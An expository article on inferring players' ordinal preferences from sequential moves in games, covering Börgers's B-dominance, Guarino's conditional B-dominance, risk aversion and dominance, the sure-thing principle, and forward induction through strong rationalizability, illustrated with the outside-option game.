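# Inferring preferences from sequential choices when only the ranking of outcomes is assumed

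## What is being inferred, and from what?

Economists and game theorists often try to infer people's preferences from their actions. In the sequential form of the problem, an agent makes several moves over time, frequently in a game where other players' moves also affect the outcome. An observer sees the moves and the outcome, and asks which rankings of all the possible outcomes, including those that never occurred, could have led the agent to act that way. For example, when a company turns down a settlement for a known sum and goes to court, its opponent would like to know which verdicts the company prefers to that sum.

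How much the observer can learn depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's preferences. The observer might assume only that the agent can rank the outcomes, or make the much stronger assumption that the agent values each one by a specific amount.

### Rankings and numbers

An ordinal preference is a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, compares this to writing the outcomes on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. This works because completeness gives every outcome a row and transitivity ensures that none needs two. Any numbering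 that gives higher rows larger numbers is an ordinal utility function, so only the order of the numbers has meaning.

Five positions in a ranking could therefore be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or, equally well, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) gives this example and holds that no behaviour could be evidence for one rising series over another. It considers buyers who get the goods they choose. When the outcome of a choice depends on chance, the two series lead to different behaviour.

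Suppose two agents rank five outcomes identically, but one has the first set of numbers as its utilities and the other has the second. Each maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Both must choose between getting the third-ranked outcome for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. For the first agent, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than the certain outcome's 3, so it chooses the certain outcome. For the second, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6, which is more than the certain outcome's 9, so it chooses the gamble.

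Numbers that do this work are cardinal utilities. Economists also call them Bernoulli utilities, after Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed maximising expected utility in 1738. Doubling them all, or adding ten to each, changes no choice between gambles. Squaring them can, as the example shows, because squaring alters the relative size of the gaps. Write u for an agent's utility. The agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and the gamble when the chance of the best outcome equals

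(u(middle) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

This break-even chance is one half for the first agent and one third for the second. It measures each agent's attitude to risk. Their shared ranking requires only that it lie strictly between 0 and 1, because we can choose numbers that give any value in that range and keep the outcomes in the same order.

### Choices between sure things

The idea of inferring a ranking from behaviour grew out of the theory of consumer demand. Hicks and Allen credited Vilfredo Pareto with proving that observable conduct can yield a scale of preferences but never a particular utility function, and they set out to rebuild demand theory on the scale alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed to begin with the choices themselves. His consistency condition, the weak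 axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y alone from any other set that also contains x. If a person's choices from a rich enough collection of menus meet this condition, some complete and transitive ranking accounts for all of them. According to Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom in 1950 to deal with three or more goods, Kenneth Arrow restated the theory for arbitrary finite menus in 1959, and Sydney Afriat devised a test for a finite record of purchases in 1967. Economists call this work revealed preference theory, and they still dispute whether choices define preferences or only give evidence of them.

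The simplest case is a choice between two options whose outcomes are certain. If Ann takes a banana when she could have had an apple, the banana ranks at least as high for her as the apple. A single choice can't show whether she prefers the banana or is indifferent, since she has to take something either way. Ten such choices cover every pair among five outcomes. Ann's attitude to risk doesn't matter, and her beliefs matter very little, though she does need to know what the options are. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses Romeo, who takes poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, to show that someone with a false belief about the options may not choose what they prefer.

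Beliefs matter far more in a game, because the outcome usually depends on someone else's move as well as the player's own. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division of money, and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Castillo, Cross and Freer point out in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings* that the proposer in effect chooses a lottery between the suggested division and nothing, with the odds set by the proposer's own estimate of the chance of acceptance. To test whether proposers behave consistently, they had to restrict those estimates. They assumed, among other things, that a proposer who knows that responders prefer one offer to another expects the preferred offer to have at least as good a chance of acceptance. They needed no assumption about beliefs for responders, who choose between two sure things.

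Another advantage of demand theory over games is that more evidence is available. Afriat's test compares a consumer's purchases at many different prices, whereas someone who watches a negotiation or a lawsuit may see it only once.

### The outside-option game

A small game shows what information such an observer has. It is a running example in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) and a standard test case in the study of games with several stages. Ann moves first. If she picks Out, the game ends with outcome z1. If she picks In, Bob learns this, and the two then choose at the same time, Ann between T and D and Bob between L and R. Their choices lead to one of four further outcomes.

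| Ann's strategy | Bob picks L | Bob picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | z1 | z1 |
| In, then T | z2 | z3 |
| In, then D | z4 | z5 |

This is a dynamic game, which means it unfolds in stages and can be described by a tree. The branches of the tree are the possible moves, and its ends are the outcomes. Information sets represent what each player knows when moving. Each information set is a point of decision, made up of all the positions in the tree that the player moving there cannot tell apart. Ann has two, one at the start and one after In. Bob has one. If the tree shows Ann's choice of T or D before Bob's move, his information set contains two positions, one after T and one after D, because he must choose without knowing which she chose.

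A strategy specifies what a player does at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out. Bob's strategies are L and R. Ann's are Out, In-T and In-D. Guarino treats "Out, but T if I had entered" and "Out, but D if I had entered" as one strategy, Out, because no move by Bob could make them lead to different outcomes.

A strategy is a plan, but the observer sees only the path of play, the moves that the players actually make. When Ann picks Out, the path is that single move, so it doesn't show what Bob would have done, or what Ann would have done after entering. If she enters, the path shows both strategies in full because this game is short. In a longer game where two players take turns to stop or continue, a stop at the second turn hides whatever either had planned for later turns. Experimenters sometimes get round this with the strategy method, in which subjects state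 in advance what they would do at every information set, but outside a laboratory the path is normally all the observer has.

The observer is trying to infer how Ann ranks the five outcomes. There are 120 possible rankings without ties, and 541 if ties are allowed. Before the first move, any of these could be Ann's.

### What the players believe

Whether Ann should enter depends on what she expects Bob to do, so explaining her choice requires describing her beliefs. In a dynamic game, one belief per player is generally not enough, because players learn during play and sometimes reach situations to which they had assigned zero probability. Game theorists therefore use a conditional belief system (Guarino's term is "conditional probability system"), which gives a player's beliefs about the others' strategies at each information set. The beliefs at each information set must assign probability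 one to the set of others' strategies that could have led there. Beliefs at different information sets must also be related by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

Suppose that before play Bob gives probability 0.80 to Out, 0.15 to In-T and 0.05 to In-D. When Ann enters, he eliminates Out and rescales the other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.75 for In-T and 0.25 for In-D. Now suppose instead that Bob was certain of Out. He then gave her entry probability zero, so Bayes' rule would have him divide zero by zero. The belief system must still include a belief for Bob at that point, but his earlier certainty doesn't determine what it is. He might think T and D equally likely, or he might ask why a sensible player would give up z1 and use the answer to draw conclusions about her next move, which game theorists call forward induction.

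Ann's own system is simpler. She learns nothing about Bob from her own decision to enter, so Bayes' rule requires her to hold the same belief at both of her information sets. A single number p, the probability she assigns to L, describes that belief.

### Why stop at the ranking?

Game theorists usually give the observer more information than a ranking. They assign a Bernoulli utility number to each outcome and treat those numbers as transparent, meaning that all players know them, know that the others know them, and so on. Guarino assumes only that the rankings are transparent, in keeping with the economist Robert Wilson's call for game theory to rely less on common knowledge. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) makes a similar assumption in a model of messages that don't directly affect payoffs, where the ranking of outcomes is public but attitudes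 to risk can vary widely.

There are practical reasons to assume only the ranking of outcomes. An observer can often tell the ranking from the situation. A plaintiff prefers a larger award to a smaller one, and a voter may have declared an order of candidates. But the strength of these preferences can't be worked out from the ranking alone. For example, the other side in a lawsuit is unlikely to know how high the chance of the largest award must be before the plaintiff would give up a middling settlement to gamble on it.

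An experimenter could try to measure a player's attitude to risk by recording which lotteries with known odds the player accepts. Guarino doubts that the results would automatically carry over to games, because a lottery involves one person and chance, while a game involves another person. Guarino cites Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who raised this difficulty in 2003 in connection with players who care about what others receive. Someone who takes bold gambles with her own winnings may act quite differently when the gamble also determines what Bob receives, because his share is then part of the outcome. The objection is conceptual, and Guarino offers no measurements of how large the discrepancy is. It also applies to the ranking of outcomes. If Ann cares about Bob's share, the sums she receives are not enough to determine her ranking, which is a good reason to try to infer it instead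 of reading it off the prizes.

### One record, two unknowns

Guarino takes the ranking as known and asks which strategies a rational player could follow. An observer who wants to recover preferences has to reason in the other direction, from the moves to the rankings. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) assumes that the analyst knows the agent's utility function but not what information the agent had. In the outside-option game, the tree specifies the information, but Ann's ranking and beliefs are both unknown.

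Suppose Ann has the ranking that Guarino uses: z2 first, then z1, then z5, with z3 and z4 tied at the bottom. Let her utilities be 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. If she gives L probability p, In-T is worth 3p to her. Out is worth 2 and In-D at most 1, so she enters if p is at least two thirds and otherwise stays out. The same ranking can therefore lead to either choice, depending on p. If the utility of z2 were 10 instead of 3, her ranking would be the same, but she would enter whenever p was at least one fifth. An observer who knows her ranking but not her utilities, and who sees her enter and pick T, can conclude only that p is greater than zero.

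Different rankings can also produce the same choice. Staying out makes sense if Ann likes z1 best. It also makes sense if she likes z2 best but ranks z3 and z5 below z1 and is convinced that Bob will pick R. Castillo and colleagues, citing work by the economist Charles Manski, make the general point that choices alone cannot be used to identify a person's decision rule separately from that person's beliefs. Some rankings can still be ruled out whatever Ann believes. If she is rational and enters, she cannot rank z1 strictly above everything else. The dominance tests of game theory extend this kind of reasoning to less obvious cases.

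For the remaining rankings, much depends on p. Suppose that Ann enters and picks T, and that the observer knows she was certain of L. This reduces to the easy case, in which Ann chooses among z1, z2 and z4 as sure things, so she must like z2 at least as much as the other two. If she had been certain of R, the observer could infer from the same two moves that she likes z3 at least as much as z1 and z5, but nothing about how she ranks z2.

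## When does a ranking of outcomes alone rule a strategy out?

Suppose an observer knows how Ann ranks the five outcomes of the outside-option game, but not what she expects Bob to do or how she feels about risk. The observer can still rule out a strategy if it would be a mistake for Ann under every belief and every set of utilities that fits her ranking. The observer can look for such strategies with dominance tests, which need only the ranking because they compare the outcomes of two strategies against the same move by Bob.

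### Strict, weak and B-dominance

One strategy strictly dominates another if it leads to a better outcome against every strategy the opponents could use. It weakly dominates the other if its outcome is at least as good against every opposing strategy and better against at least one.

Strict dominance rules out only strategies that a rational player would never use, but it misses some that are mistakes under every belief. Weak dominance rules out some strategies that a rational player might use. If the dominating strategy does better only against moves that Ann is certain Bob won't make, she loses nothing by choosing the dominated one.

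In *Pure Strategy Dominance*, Börgers (1993) proposed a test that falls between the two, which Guarino calls B-dominance. A strategy fails it if, for every nonempty set of the opponents' strategies, some other pure strategy (one that involves no randomising) weakly dominates it on that set. The dominating strategy can differ from one set to the next. Bob has two strategies, so there are three sets to check: L alone, R alone, and both together.

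A strictly dominated strategy is strictly dominated on every set of the opponents' strategies, so it also fails Börgers's test. A strategy that fails Börgers's test is also weakly dominated, because the set of all the opponents' strategies is one of the sets to check. Two rankings in the outside-option game show that neither converse holds.

Suppose first that Ann likes z3 best, then z1 and z5 equally, then z4, then z2. In-D leads to z4 against L and z5 against R. Nothing strictly dominates it, since Out only ties with it against R and In-T does worse against L. But it fails Börgers's test, because Out is better against L alone, In-T is better against R alone, and Out weakly dominates it on the two together. The test is right to rule In-D out, because no belief supports it. If Ann gives L any chance, Out is better, and if she is certain of R, In-T is better.

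Now suppose z3 moves to the bottom of the ranking and the rest stays the same. Out still weakly dominates In-D, but no strategy beats In-D against R alone any more, so In-D passes Börgers's test. If Ann is certain of R, she is indifferent between Out and In-D and could reasonably pick either.

Both examples depend on a tie. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) notes that B-dominance coincides with strict dominance by pure strategies when all payoffs are distinct. Without ties, a strategy that weakly dominates another on the full set must do strictly better everywhere on that set. But ties are common in games with several stages, even if the player is never indifferent between two outcomes, because different plans often lead to the same outcome. For example, if Bob ends the game before Ann moves, all her plans lead to the same outcome.

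### Why the dominating strategy has to be pure

Game theory textbooks usually let a mixed strategy, which chooses among pure strategies at random, dominate another strategy. But to compare a sure outcome with a lottery, an observer must know more than the ranking of outcomes. Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, illustrate this with a bet on a World Cup final between Argentina and Germany. Backing the winner has a utility of 2, backing the loser has a utility of 0, and not betting has a utility of γ, which is between 0 and 2.

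| Strategy | Argentina wins | Germany wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Argentina | 2 | 0 |
| Bet on Germany | 0 | 2 |
| Don't bet | γ | γ |

No pure strategy dominates any other. Tossing a coin to decide which team to back has an expected utility of 1 whoever wins, so it strictly dominates not betting if γ is less than 1. If γ is 1 or more, no mixture strictly dominates not betting. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only the ranking can't tell whether not betting is a mistake.

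Epstein (1997), in *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium*, excludes randomising for a different reason, citing the common view that people don't randomise when they make decisions. That objection has less force here, because a dominating mixture is useful to the observer even if nobody would randomise. It shows that, whatever a person believes, at least one of the pure bets is better than not betting.

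### Börgers's theorem

Börgers proved that, in games where players choose once and at the same time, a strategy passes his test if and only if it is a best reply for some utilities that fit the ranking and some belief about the opponents.

A best reply must pass the test because no other strategy can weakly dominate it on the set of opposing strategies to which the player's belief gives positive probability. A strategy that did would be at least as good in every case the player thinks possible and better in at least one, so it would have higher expected utility than the best reply, which is impossible.

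For the converse, we have to find suitable utilities and a suitable belief. Suppose that no strategy weakly dominates s on some set of n opposing strategies. Number the outcomes from the bottom of the ranking, with 1 for the worst and ties sharing a number. Then set the utilities so that

u(rank k) − u(rank k − 1) = 1 / (n + 1)^k.

The gaps shrink so quickly that each is more than n times the sum of all the gaps above it. A player who drops one place therefore loses more than n times what they could gain by rising to the top. The belief assigns each opposing strategy in the set a probability proportional to (n + 1)^k, where k is the rank of the outcome that s leads to against it.

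Any rival to s either ties with s throughout the set or does worse somewhere, because it doesn't weakly dominate s there. Wherever the rival does worse, its expected loss is at least a fixed amount c, because the probabilities exactly offset the shrinking gaps. Wherever it does better, its expected gain is less than c/n. It can do better in at most n − 1 cases, so its gains can't make up for even one loss, and s is a best reply.

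For example, the ranking at the end of the previous section puts z2 first, then z1, then z5, with z3 and z4 tied last. With n = 2, the formula gives these outcomes utilities in the proportions 13, 12, 9, 0 and 0. If Ann thinks L and R are equally likely, Out is worth 12 to her, In-T 6.5 and In-D 4.5, so she stays out. If she gives L a probability of 27/28, In-T is worth about 12.5 and beats Out, but no belief justifies In-D.

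The theorem also clarifies how B-dominance relates to mixtures. David Pearce proved in 1984 that, for known utilities, a strategy is never a best reply exactly when some mixed strategy strictly dominates it. So if a strategy fails Börgers's test, a dominating mixture must exist for every set of utilities that fits the ranking, although the mixture may differ from one set to another. An observer who knows only the ranking can therefore be sure that such a mixture exists, but can't tell which one it is. In the earlier example, z3 is ranked best, then z1 and z5 tied, then z4, then z2. If their utilities are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, playing In-T with a positive probability below one half and staying out otherwise strictly dominates In-D. If the utility of z2 were −97 instead, the probability would have to be below 1/99.

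If players also reason about each other's rationality, the observer can apply the test again to the remaining strategies. According to *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, Börgers showed that the order of elimination does not affect the result.

### Games with several stages

A table of strategies doesn't show when each player moves or what they know at the time, so Börgers's test can miss obvious mistakes. Suppose we add a stage to the outside-option game in which Bob can walk away before Ann does anything. If he stays, the game goes on as before. If he walks away, all of Ann's strategies lead to the same outcome, so none of them dominates another on the set containing only Bob's strategy of walking away. Every one of her strategies therefore passes Börgers's test, whatever her ranking. In terms of beliefs, Ann has no reason to prefer one strategy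 to another if she is certain that Bob will leave.

But if Bob stays, Ann has to make a real choice, and she can no longer believe that he has left. Guarino therefore applies Börgers's test separately at each of a player's information sets. At each one, the observer keeps only the player's and opponents' strategies that allow play to reach it. A strategy fails conditional B-dominance if it fails the test at one or more of the information sets it allows play to reach.

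We can apply this to In-D in the original outside-option game, using Guarino's ranking (z2, then z1, then z5, with z3 and z4 tied last). Ann's first information set is the start of the game, where all three of her strategies are available.

| Set of Bob's strategies | Outcome of In-D | What dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| L alone | z4 | Out (z1) and In-T (z2) |
| R alone | z5 | Out (z1) |
| L and R | z4 or z5 | Out (z1 in both cases) |

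Some strategy dominates In-D on every set, so In-D fails. Out strictly dominates it, so the simplest test would have been enough to rule it out.

At Ann's second information set, after she has entered, only In-T and In-D are left. Against R alone, In-D leads to z5 and In-T leads to z3. Ann prefers z5, so In-D passes there. D is a good move for someone who has already entered and expects R. Ann's mistake was entering, because she should have stayed out if she expected R, and she learns nothing new about Bob from entering.

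Her other two strategies pass because Out is best against R alone, and In-T is best against L alone, both at the start and after entry. An observer who knows the ranking can therefore predict that if Ann enters and is rational, she will pick T. If we add the stage in which Bob can walk away, In-D still fails the conditional test, although it passes Börgers's original one.

Guarino proves that the conditional test is never stricter than weak dominance. If no other strategy weakly dominates a strategy in the table for the whole game, the undominated strategy passes the test at every information set it allows.

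### Why the conditional test is exact

Guarino calls a strategy sequentially rational if a single utility function and a single conditional belief system make it a best reply at every information set it allows. A strategy is sequentially rational if and only if it passes the conditional B-dominance test (Guarino's Theorem 1).

One half of the proof repeats the earlier argument at each information set. If a strategy is a best reply at an information set, no other strategy can weakly dominate it against the opposing strategies the player considers possible there.

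The other half must use the same utilities at every information set and beliefs connected by Bayes' rule. The first requirement is easy to meet, because the same utilities, with the rapidly shrinking gaps described above, work for every strategy and every set of opposing strategies.

To construct the beliefs, we start at the player's first information set with a belief that makes the strategy a best reply there, and we update it by Bayes' rule as play goes on. The strategy remains a best reply after any event to which the player had given positive probability, because if a different continuation were better at that point, including it in the original plan would have made the plan better from the start. If play reaches an information set to which the player had given probability zero, Bayes' rule places no constraint on the new belief, so we can construct another from scratch, using a set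 of opposing strategies on which nothing dominates the player's strategy. Repeating this at each such information set produces a complete belief system.

The test is lenient because a player surprised by an opponent's move may adopt any new belief consistent with the moves so far, including the belief that the move was a blunder. Forward induction restricts such beliefs.

### Do players have to maximise expected utility?

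So far rationality has meant maximising expected utility, but not everyone accepts that definition. Epstein suggests that many economists would consider transitivity and monotonicity more basic to rationality than the other axioms behind expected utility. Under monotonicity, a player likes one strategy at least as much as another if its outcome is at least as good in every case, and likes it more if its outcome is also better in some case the player takes seriously.

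Leonard Savage derived expected utility from a list of axioms in 1954, and the third, P3, is a form of monotonicity. Lo (2000), in *Rationalizability and the savage axioms*, showed that an observer who sees a single choice from a finite set of options can't distinguish someone who maximises expected utility from someone whose preferences merely satisfy P3. Börgers's theorem helps to explain why. A person with monotonic preferences never picks an option that another weakly dominates on the set of cases they take seriously. Their choice therefore passes Börgers's test, so some utilities and some belief would make it a best reply, even if the person never calculates an expected utility.

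Lo's result doesn't require Savage's second axiom, P2, which most economists call the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage himself used the phrase for an informal idea that motivated both P2 and P3. P2 requires that if two options have the same consequence when some event doesn't occur, a person's preference between them doesn't depend on what that consequence is.

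Daniel Ellsberg described a well-known violation of expected utility in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The only difference between the two pairs of bets is that yellow also wins in the second pair. No single estimate of the number of black balls explains both preferences, since the first requires fewer than 30 and the second more than 30. But an observer who sees only one of the choices can explain it with expected utility, as Lo's result implies.

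When choices come in sequence, a player who violates P2 may make a plan and later not want to carry it out. Suppose that someone will draw a ball and announce whether it is yellow, and that if it isn't, the player must bet on red or black. A player with Ellsberg's preferences will plan to bet on red if yellow pays nothing, and on black if yellow pays the prize. Once the player hears that the ball isn't yellow, it no longer matters what yellow would have paid, so the two situations are identical. In at least one of them, the player will have no strict preference for carrying out the plan, and may well prefer to abandon it.

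Sequential rationality requires a plan to be best at every information set it allows. Guarino therefore uses a conditional form of monotonicity, which applies at each information set to the opponents' strategies that could have led there, and shows that it leads to the same observable choices as expected utility with Bayesian updating. Unlike Lo, Guarino needs the sure-thing principle (P2). The argument draws on Paolo Ghirardato's 2002 result that if a player's later preferences always agree with the original plan and ignore whatever can no longer happen, the original preferences must satisfy P2.

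The axiom is needed here to derive the player's preferences at every information set from one preference over whole plans. An observer could instead assume a separate monotonic preference at each information set. A strategy that was best according to all of them would still pass the conditional test, even if they couldn't all be derived from a single preference over plans. A violation of the sure-thing principle therefore undermines the interpretation of the player as one consistent planner, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a choice that fails the test.

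### Risk aversion and the range of justifiable strategies

B-dominance allows for every attitude to risk that fits the ranking. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, studied how the set of rationalizable strategies changes with players' attitudes to risk when their rankings stay fixed. Rationalizable strategies are those that rational players might use if they also reason about each other's rationality. He found that this set always grows as players become more risk-averse and shrinks as they become more risk-loving.

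Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) give a short argument in *The comparative statics of dominance* that a strategy strictly dominated for one player is also dominated for any less risk-averse player with the same ranking of outcomes. If a mixture strictly dominates a strategy, then against each opposing strategy the player prefers the mixture's lottery to the strategy's sure outcome. A less risk-averse player with the same ranking also prefers each of these lotteries, so the same mixture dominates the strategy for that player too. It follows that a justifiable strategy remains justifiable when the player becomes more risk-averse and the ranking stays the same.

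They also proved a converse. Apart from some degenerate cases, a change in utilities enlarges the set of justifiable strategies in every finite game only if it makes the player more risk-averse against each of the opponents' strategies. If only pure strategies can dominate, risk aversion no longer matters, because any change in utilities that preserves the order of the outcomes leaves the surviving strategies the same.

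An agent may be able to replace a disappointing outcome with a fallback, such as another job offer, that the observer doesn't know about. Curello and colleagues show that gaining a fallback has the same effect on behaviour as becoming less risk-averse, so a hidden fallback can't explain a choice that would be dominated without it.

Weinstein found that the rationalizable set stops growing once players are extremely risk-averse. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* reports that, in games without indifference, the limit is the set that survives when only pure strategies can dominate. B-dominance is thus the test for an extremely risk-averse player. In the World Cup bet, for example, as γ rises from 0 towards 2, not betting becomes justifiable at γ = 1 and remains so.

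Gafarov and Salcedo measure a player's caution at an outcome by timidity, which is the loss from getting the next-worse outcome instead, divided by the gain from getting the best one. Let K be the smaller of the number of the player's own strategies and the number of the opponents'. If timidity is at least K − 1 at every outcome, any strategy dominated by a mixture is also dominated by a pure strategy. In the World Cup example, K is 2, so the threshold is 1. The player's timidity at the outcome of not betting is γ/(2 − γ), which reaches 1 exactly when γ does.

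The requirement becomes extreme in larger games. With ten strategies on each side and no ties, ten ranked outcomes can follow from each opposing strategy, and the condition requires timidity of at least 9. If the gap between the best two outcomes is 1, the next gap down must be at least 9, the one after that at least 90, and so on, until the gap between the worst two is at least 90 million. This condition is sufficient, and a particular strategy may need much less timidity. But Gafarov and Salcedo found that the risk aversion required has no upper limit as games grow, and that the resulting player sometimes behaves almost as if only the worst case mattered.

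### How much does passing the test show?

If a strategy fails the test, no belief and no attitude to risk could make it a best reply, so either the player isn't rational in this sense or the observer has the wrong ranking. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use the strategy method to check whether subjects are rational in this sense, without assuming anything about their attitudes to risk.

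A pass is much weaker evidence, because a strategy passes whenever suitable utilities and beliefs exist, even if they are implausible or the player doesn't have them. With Guarino's ranking, two of Ann's three strategies pass, so someone who chose among the three at random would look rational two times out of three.

Guarino gives another example of how much information the observer loses by not knowing the utilities. Ann can stay out and get a utility of 0, or enter and choose among T, M and D.

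| Ann's strategy | Bob picks L | Bob picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 0 |
| In, then T | 3 | 0 |
| In, then M | 0 | 3 |
| In, then D | 1 | 1 |

If these numbers are known utilities, D is a mistake, because tossing a coin to choose between T and M has an expected utility of 1.5 against either of Bob's strategies. If they show only the ranking, it does not rule D out, because raising the middle outcome from 1 to 2 would preserve the ranking and make D the best choice if Ann thought L and R equally likely. The difference becomes larger when both players reason about each other. For the payoffs that Guarino gives Bob, repeated elimination leaves six pairs of strategies when only the rankings are known, but when the utilities are known it leaves only the pair in which Ann plays T and Bob plays L.

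An observer who also knows an upper limit on Ann's risk aversion can sometimes rule out more strategies than her ranking of outcomes alone allows. If a mixture strictly dominates a strategy at that limit, the strategy is also a mistake for every less risk-averse player with the same ranking. In the World Cup example, an observer who is confident that γ is no higher than 0.9 can rule out not betting.

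## What is forward induction, and what does it eliminate?

Conditional B-dominance allows a surprised player to dismiss an opponent's move as a blunder. A player who reasons by forward induction first looks for a rational plan that includes the surprising move and uses that plan to predict what the opponent will do next.

For the outside-option game, Guarino gives Ann the same ranking as before and adds one for Bob. Each cell of the table lists Ann's number first and Bob's second. The numbers represent only how each player ranks the outcomes.

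| Ann's strategy | Bob picks L | Bob picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then D | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Ann enters, she gives up 2. She could get at most 1 with D but 3 with T, so Bob should expect T and pick L. If Ann foresees this, she enters.

Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, doesn't give a single prediction here. In one equilibrium Ann enters and plays T, and Bob plays L. In another she stays out because Bob plans to play R, which doesn't affect his outcome because she never enters. Requiring sensible play in the second stage doesn't remove this equilibrium, because R would be a best reply after entry if Ann then played D.

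### From Kohlberg to Battigalli

According to Guarino, Elon Kohlberg described the idea privately to David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1980 and presented it at a conference in 1981, in an unpublished paper. Kreps and Wilson mentioned it in print in 1982. It became widely known through a 1986 article by Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. They imagined the player who has entered making a speech that begins, "Look, I had the opportunity to get 2 for sure". Ann doesn't need to make the speech, because Bob can infer its content from her entry.

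Kohlberg and Mertens used the idea to choose among equilibria, as did much of the later work. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and Kreps applied it to signalling games, in which a player with private information sends a message that directly reduces their own payoff. More recent definitions include those of Man (2012) and of Govindan and Wilson, in *On Forward Induction* (2009). Govindan and Wilson start from a candidate outcome and call a strategy relevant if some equilibrium with that outcome makes it an optimal reply at every information set it allows. The outcome passes if it results from an equilibrium in which players consider only relevant strategies possible at every information set that relevant strategies could have reached.

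We can apply this to the outcome in which Ann stays out, treating the numbers in the table as known utilities. In one equilibrium with this outcome, Bob would play L with probability two thirds if Ann entered. In-T is then worth exactly 2 to her, so it is relevant, while In-D is not, because it is never worth more than 1. After entry Bob must therefore expect T and play L. But then Ann would rather enter, so forward induction eliminates this outcome.

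Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, objected that in such definitions the meaning of a surprising move depends on which equilibrium is under test. Some versions assume that the surprising player believes in a different equilibrium, and he asked why that player should be the one who is mistaken. He also repeated an argument by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce that people who play a game once, without talking beforehand, have no reason to predict each other correctly. An observer with a single record of play therefore can't assume that Ann predicted Bob's behavior correctly, so the rest of this section follows the approach Pearce began in 1984, which doesn't assume equilibrium.

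Forward induction rests on a principle that Battigalli (1996) formulated in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*. Players should always believe that their opponents are using one of the "most rational" combinations of strategies consistent with what they have seen. Rationality therefore comes in degrees, and a player who can no longer believe that an opponent is fully rational should still prefer an explanation in which the opponent is slightly irrational to one in which the opponent is completely irrational.

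### Strong rationalizability

Strong rationalizability turns this principle into a procedure. Suppose for now that the players' utilities are known. R(0) contains every strategy, and R(1) contains those that are sequentially rational. A strategy is in R(2) if it is sequentially rational given a belief system that assigns probability one to the opponents' strategies in R(1) at every information set those strategies could have reached. At any other information set, the player may believe anything consistent with the moves so far.

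For R(3), the player must believe in R(2) wherever play is consistent with it, and in R(1) wherever play is consistent with R(1) but not R(2). Elsewhere, the player's beliefs are unrestricted. Later sets follow the same pattern. Each lies inside the one before it, and in a finite game they eventually stop shrinking. The strategies that remain are called strongly rationalizable.

The sets form a hierarchy of hypotheses about the opponents, and players always hold the strongest one consistent with the moves so far. Game theorists call this strong belief. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Catonini, 2025) defines strong belief in an event as assigning it probability one after every observation consistent with it.

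Critics thought the idea contradictory, because it describes what rational players would believe in situations that rational players never reach. Battigalli gives the example of a game in which the first player can stop at once or make one of two moves that the second player can't tell apart. One of these moves is worse for the first player than stopping, whatever the second player does. The second player should therefore infer that the first player made the other move, but the best reply to that move leaves the first player worse off than stopping. If both are rational, the second player never gets a turn, yet the first player stops only because of what the second would have inferred. Perhaps the first player could gain by pretending to be irrational.

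Battigalli accepts that the theory ignores this kind of manipulation but denies that the theory is contradictory. The players need to share a belief in the theory only at the start of the game. After that, the hierarchy determines which hypothesis a surprised player adopts. His defence makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't show that real players share such a hierarchy.

An observer can find the strongly rationalizable strategies without constructing any beliefs. Shimoji and Watson (1998), in *Conditional dominance, rationalizability, and game forms*, proved that these strategies are exactly the ones that survive iterated conditional dominance. In each round, the observer considers only the remaining strategies and tests each one at every information set it allows. The observer eliminates a strategy if a mixed strategy strictly dominates it at any of those information sets, and stops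 testing at an information set once no remaining combination of strategies reaches it. Schipper (2023), in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*, extended the equivalence to games in which players may not know that some moves exist.

Guarino replaces the test in each round with conditional B-dominance and calls the resulting procedure iterative conditional B-dominance. The procedure requires only the players' rankings of outcomes. After every round, the remaining strategies are those that survive an ordinal version of strong rationalizability, in which any utilities that fit the ranking can justify a strategy.

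### Three rounds in the outside-option game

The table shows how the ordinal procedure works on the game at the start of this section.

| Round | Strategy that fails | Reason | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-D | Out gives Ann 2, and In-D gives her at most 1 | Out and In-T for Ann, L and R for Bob |
| 2 | R | After entry only In-T is left, and against it L gives Bob 1 and R gives him 0 | Out and In-T for Ann, L for Bob |
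| 3 | Out | Against L, In-T gives Ann 3 and Out gives her 2 | In-T for Ann, L for Bob |

The first round requires only that Ann be rational. The second also requires Bob to be rational and to still believe that Ann is rational after she enters, even if he had been certain she wouldn't. The third also requires Ann to expect both of these things of Bob.

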